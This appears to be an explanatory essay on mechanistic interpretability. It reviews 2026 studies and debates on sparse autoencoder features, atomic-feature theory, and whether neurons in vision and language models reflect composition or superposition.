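An SAE rebuilds an activation vector by adding directions, but the effects of those directions on the network's output need not add up, because later layers are nonlinear. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how close the effects come to adding up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features, removed 384 different subsets of them, and recorded how each removal affected a behaviour such as making a verb agree with its subject. They used 256 of the subsets to estimate a fixed effect for each feature, and the other 128 to test whether the sum of the removed features' effects predicted the result.

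The experiments covered six behaviours in each of three language models. In all 18 cases, adding up effects worked better for the SAE's features than for random rotations of the same directions. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, adding up effects left about 2% of the variation unexplained for the SAE features and 12% for the rotated ones. Allowing for interactions between pairs raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.978 to 0.996.

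Effects added up much less well when the researchers steered a model by adding features. They tested combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B on a set of exam questions. Predictions based on each direction's separate effect had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the measured effects. Including pairwise effects raised the correlation to 0.78 but still left about 39% of the variation unexplained. The effects of individual features are therefore a poor guide to steering with several at once.

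Additive effects also don't show that the features are basic. A "red triangle" unit and a "large" unit could have perfectly additive effects even if the network represents red and triangle separately.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions under which the set of basic, or "atomic", features is unique. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a list of M, and the features' strengths can be recovered from the vector. Suppose also that every set of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Then any other dictionary that satisfies the same recoverability condition needs at least K active features to reproduce all the vectors exactly. A dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K active features for some inputs.

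In one example, a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk needs only the word "sidewalktree" until they have to describe a tree on its own. The same applies to conjunction units. If "red" and "triangle" vary in strength independently, no single fixed direction can replace both. In the first dataset used by Anders and colleagues, the strengths were in a fixed ratio, so one direction was enough.

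Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature and only approximate the activations. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common atomic features, if those features are common enough relative to the ones that don't fit. The same features should then appear in larger SAEs. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-unit SAEs had a match in every larger one. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

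Some units in the smaller SAEs were mixtures, which Peng and colleagues call molecules. One combined mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. A small SAE also had a unit for words beginning with "a", but SAEs of intermediate size instead had units that mixed "a" with longer prefixes such as "ab" and "ap". The general "a" unit returned at the largest sizes, alongside separate units for the longer prefixes. The general unit also stopped disappearing when the researchers allowed more active units in the smaller SAEs. This suggests that overly strict sparsity caused the disappearance, and that at least some of the composed units Leask and colleagues found might be avoidable.

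The 70% figure is weaker evidence for atomic features than it looks, because Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. An equal mixture of "red" and "triangle" has a similarity of 0.707 with each, so it could count as a match for either one. When they instead matched units by how their activations varied across texts, 60% persisted in one model and 66% in the other. Their analysis of molecules also assumes that the directions in the largest SAE are atoms rather than mixtures. They studied only embedding models, so the results may not carry over to the internal activations of models that generate text.

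## Has composition been mistaken for superposition in real networks?

Researchers now use Olah's note to help explain superposition to newcomers. *Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers* recommends it just after explaining how a vector space can hold more features than it has dimensions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes a similar distinction and lists three ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition: the features may be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons, as in the rotated code; the network may represent features nonlinearly; or it may have a compositional representation without features.

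The vocabulary is still unsettled, though. In physics, "superposition" means adding things together, which is close to how Olah later described composition. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes a July 2024 update in which Olah lists "composition as addition" as a property of linear representations. A physicist could therefore use "superposition" for the combination of "green" and "square" in a green square, which is a composition in Olah's terms.

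Whether real networks use composition or superposition became a public dispute in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the standard examples of superposition, including one that Cammarata had helped discover.

### The car and the dogs

Cammarata and Olah found that example in InceptionV1 in 2019 and published it with colleagues the next year. A car feature seemed to be spread across neurons that otherwise detected dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" there for later use. If a car activates several dog neurons in a combination that no dog produces, a later neuron can recover "car" from a weighted sum of them, much as A + B − C picks out green in the six-neuron code.

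Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. If so, the network doesn't use the pattern, so it isn't a stored car feature. Cammarata attributes the pattern to "ordinary generalization and composition" and knows of no other published circuit like it.

Another famous neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. That would be a clear case of composition mistaken for superposition. Similarly, a "green" neuron in the semi-local code responds to green squares and green stars, and a researcher who considered only shape would call it polysemantic.

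The last layer of InceptionV1 was a bigger puzzle, since researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons can't fully explain why the original ones were so hard to interpret, because the retrained network had no more of them. There may not have been much of a shortage anyway, since the original layer has 1,024 neurons (counting copies at different image positions as one) and the network sorts images into 1,000 categories.

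Smaller networks are a harder test. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them readable at every size. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller networks and split into neurons for particular kinds in the larger ones. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues instead gave sparse features overlapping patterns when there wasn't room for all of them. But broad neurons don't rule out overlap. Several broad car neurons could together encode the exact kind of car, as in coarse coding, and reading them one at a time wouldn't reveal this.

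### Two meanings of superposition

Cammarata also uses "superposition" more narrowly than Olah does. In the essay, a network in superposition puts unrelated things on one neuron simply because they don't interfere, so which things share a neuron is almost arbitrary. If they turn out to be related, that counts against superposition.

Related features sharing a neuron is not evidence against superposition in Olah's sense. In the six-neuron code, the related properties green and red share neuron A, which works because no object is both. Related properties often exclude each other like this, so a network that used its neurons efficiently might well represent related features with the same neuron.

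The essay's main alternative explanation is "recursive generalization". In Cammarata's example, a neuron that detected "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why one neuron detects such different strings, but we would still need to know whether later layers treat them alike. If later layers use other neurons to distinguish "do it yourself" from the remaining "iy" words, the neuron is helping to carry two features, even if recursive generalization explains how it came to detect both.

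### Neurons in language models

The newer studies examine neurons in MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the blocks of neurons found in most layers of a language model. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

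If a neuron's positive activations mean one thing and its negative activations mean something unrelated, both poles count as clean, but the neuron holds two features. The smallest example of superposition from Elhage and colleagues worked this way. A network could therefore have up to twice as many features as neurons even if every pole were clean.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups, the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then sorted these connections into "modes". Most neurons had one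 mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is fairly easy because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron's subject. More impressively, Tigges and colleagues could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. We would expect this if the descriptions identify real features, because a purer example should produce a stronger response. But text that combines two unrelated triggers could also exceed the corpus maximum, so it matters what the strongly activating texts contain.

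Shared triggers can also be misleading because unrelated inputs may call for the same output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

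I find this stronger evidence than an audit of what makes neurons fire.

Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running total. If two features with unrelated effects shared a neuron, the neuron would add part of both effects whenever either feature was present, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap rarely saw such mixtures, although their test might miss a vector with small parts of many concepts.

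They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This looks like composition, because the fact is distributed over neurons the way a green square is distributed over "green" and "square", and each part is still interpretable.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a computation needs. They used sentences where Llama 3.1 8B has to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, so neurons captured the computation about as compactly as SAE features.

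Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because researchers used the MLP's output, where a final matrix has already mixed the neurons. In a first comparison, Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times as large when they used entries of that output instead of neuron activations. They suggest this is because the neurons form a privileged basis and the output doesn't. So some of the apparent superposition may have come from measuring along the wrong axes, the case Olah had set aside as trivial.

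### Replies to the neuron studies

Some researchers thought the essay promised too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Those combinations are also where we would have to look for superposition.

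inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons must stay on per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within each of the four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

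The reply also qualifies the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues had left one group of neurons, the always-on "shared expert", untouched. inneratom-ai included that group and found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. It is unknown whether this also happens in Goodfire's model.

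The 286,000 neurons don't contradict the 200 that Arora and colleagues found. The circuits in Arora's study only had to preserve a choice between two verb forms, with the other neurons held at their averages, whereas inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and measured predictions in general. We also can't tell composition from superposition by counting active neurons, because the semi-local and dense codes in Thorpe's example both have an average of two active neurons.

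### The vector that the layers share

Even if every neuron were perfectly readable, features could still overlap elsewhere in the model. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer reads from a shared vector called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or 458,752 in total, and its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so the vectors that the neurons add to the stream can't all be perpendicular.

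Counting all the layers together makes sense because Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. If directions changed their meaning at every layer, we could learn less about crowding from the total.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and overlap in both places would cause too much interference. Correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the overlap saved. Linsefors also points out that when a Goodfire method was used to split a model's weights into components, the MLPs had fewer active components than neurons.

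But the number of neurons doesn't prove superposition in the residual stream either. All 458,752 vectors could be sums of a few thousand basic features, just as sixteen coloured shapes are combinations of eight properties. For instance, a Titanic neuron might add "ship", "disaster" and "film", and share each of these features with many other neurons. The residual stream would then be compositional, with no superposition in Olah's sense. To show superposition, researchers would have to find more than 4,096 features that later layers can read separately.

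The figures from inneratom-ai give some reason to expect such sharing. The largest Gemma 3 model has 286,000 neurons per token and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, or about 53 neurons per dimension. Later layers can't recover that many separate activations from the vector. They must receive sums that merge the contributions of many neurons, so the individual neuron can't always be the unit they read.

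Overlap in the residual stream also makes it harder to get from readable neurons to readable circuits. The direct connection between an earlier neuron and a later one depends on how much the vector the first adds overlaps with the direction the second reads. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, so almost every pair of neurons has some connection, whether or not the model uses it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Some of these weights may be large even though the two components they connect are never active together, which would make them look like part of a circuit. Turner and colleagues point out that this problem would remain even with a perfect set of features.

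### How to tell the two apart

A simple test could help explain why the neuron responds to both cats and cars. If it detects a V shape, it should respond to V-shaped things that are neither cats nor cars, and it should stop responding to a cat when the V is hidden. If it stores two unrelated features, a V alone should have little effect. Without a test like this, a shared shape is weak evidence that the neuron detects that shape, because almost any two pictures have some shape in common.

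We can also check whether a later neuron recovers a feature from a group of neurons when none of them represents it alone. Superposition requires such a neuron, and Cammarata claims the car circuit has none. Finding one wouldn't be enough to show superposition, since a neuron that detects green squares also combines "green" and "square". The recovered feature has to be something other than a combination of what the individual neurons represent, as "car" would be if the network stored it on dog neurons.

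Adding vectors and watching the model's behaviour is a less reliable test. Hewitt trained two steering vectors that each steer a model towards one task, but their sum steers it towards an unrelated task. Vectors that work separately can therefore fail to compose. Another vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt looked for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show how often a model's own features behave this way.

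Composition and superposition should differ most on combinations of features that rarely occur in training, because features that share neurons in superposition will interfere when a researcher forces them to occur together. Tests on ordinary text could miss this interference, so the choice of test data matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used, and proposed trying jailbreaks, strings of random words, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

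The concern in that reply was safety, since an explanation is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. But random words would also be a good test for superposition, because they combine features that don't usually occur together in normal text. If the neuron descriptions predicted activations on random words as well as they do on ordinary text, that would be strong evidence for composition. If they did worse, we would still have to rule out that the model processes nonsense differently.
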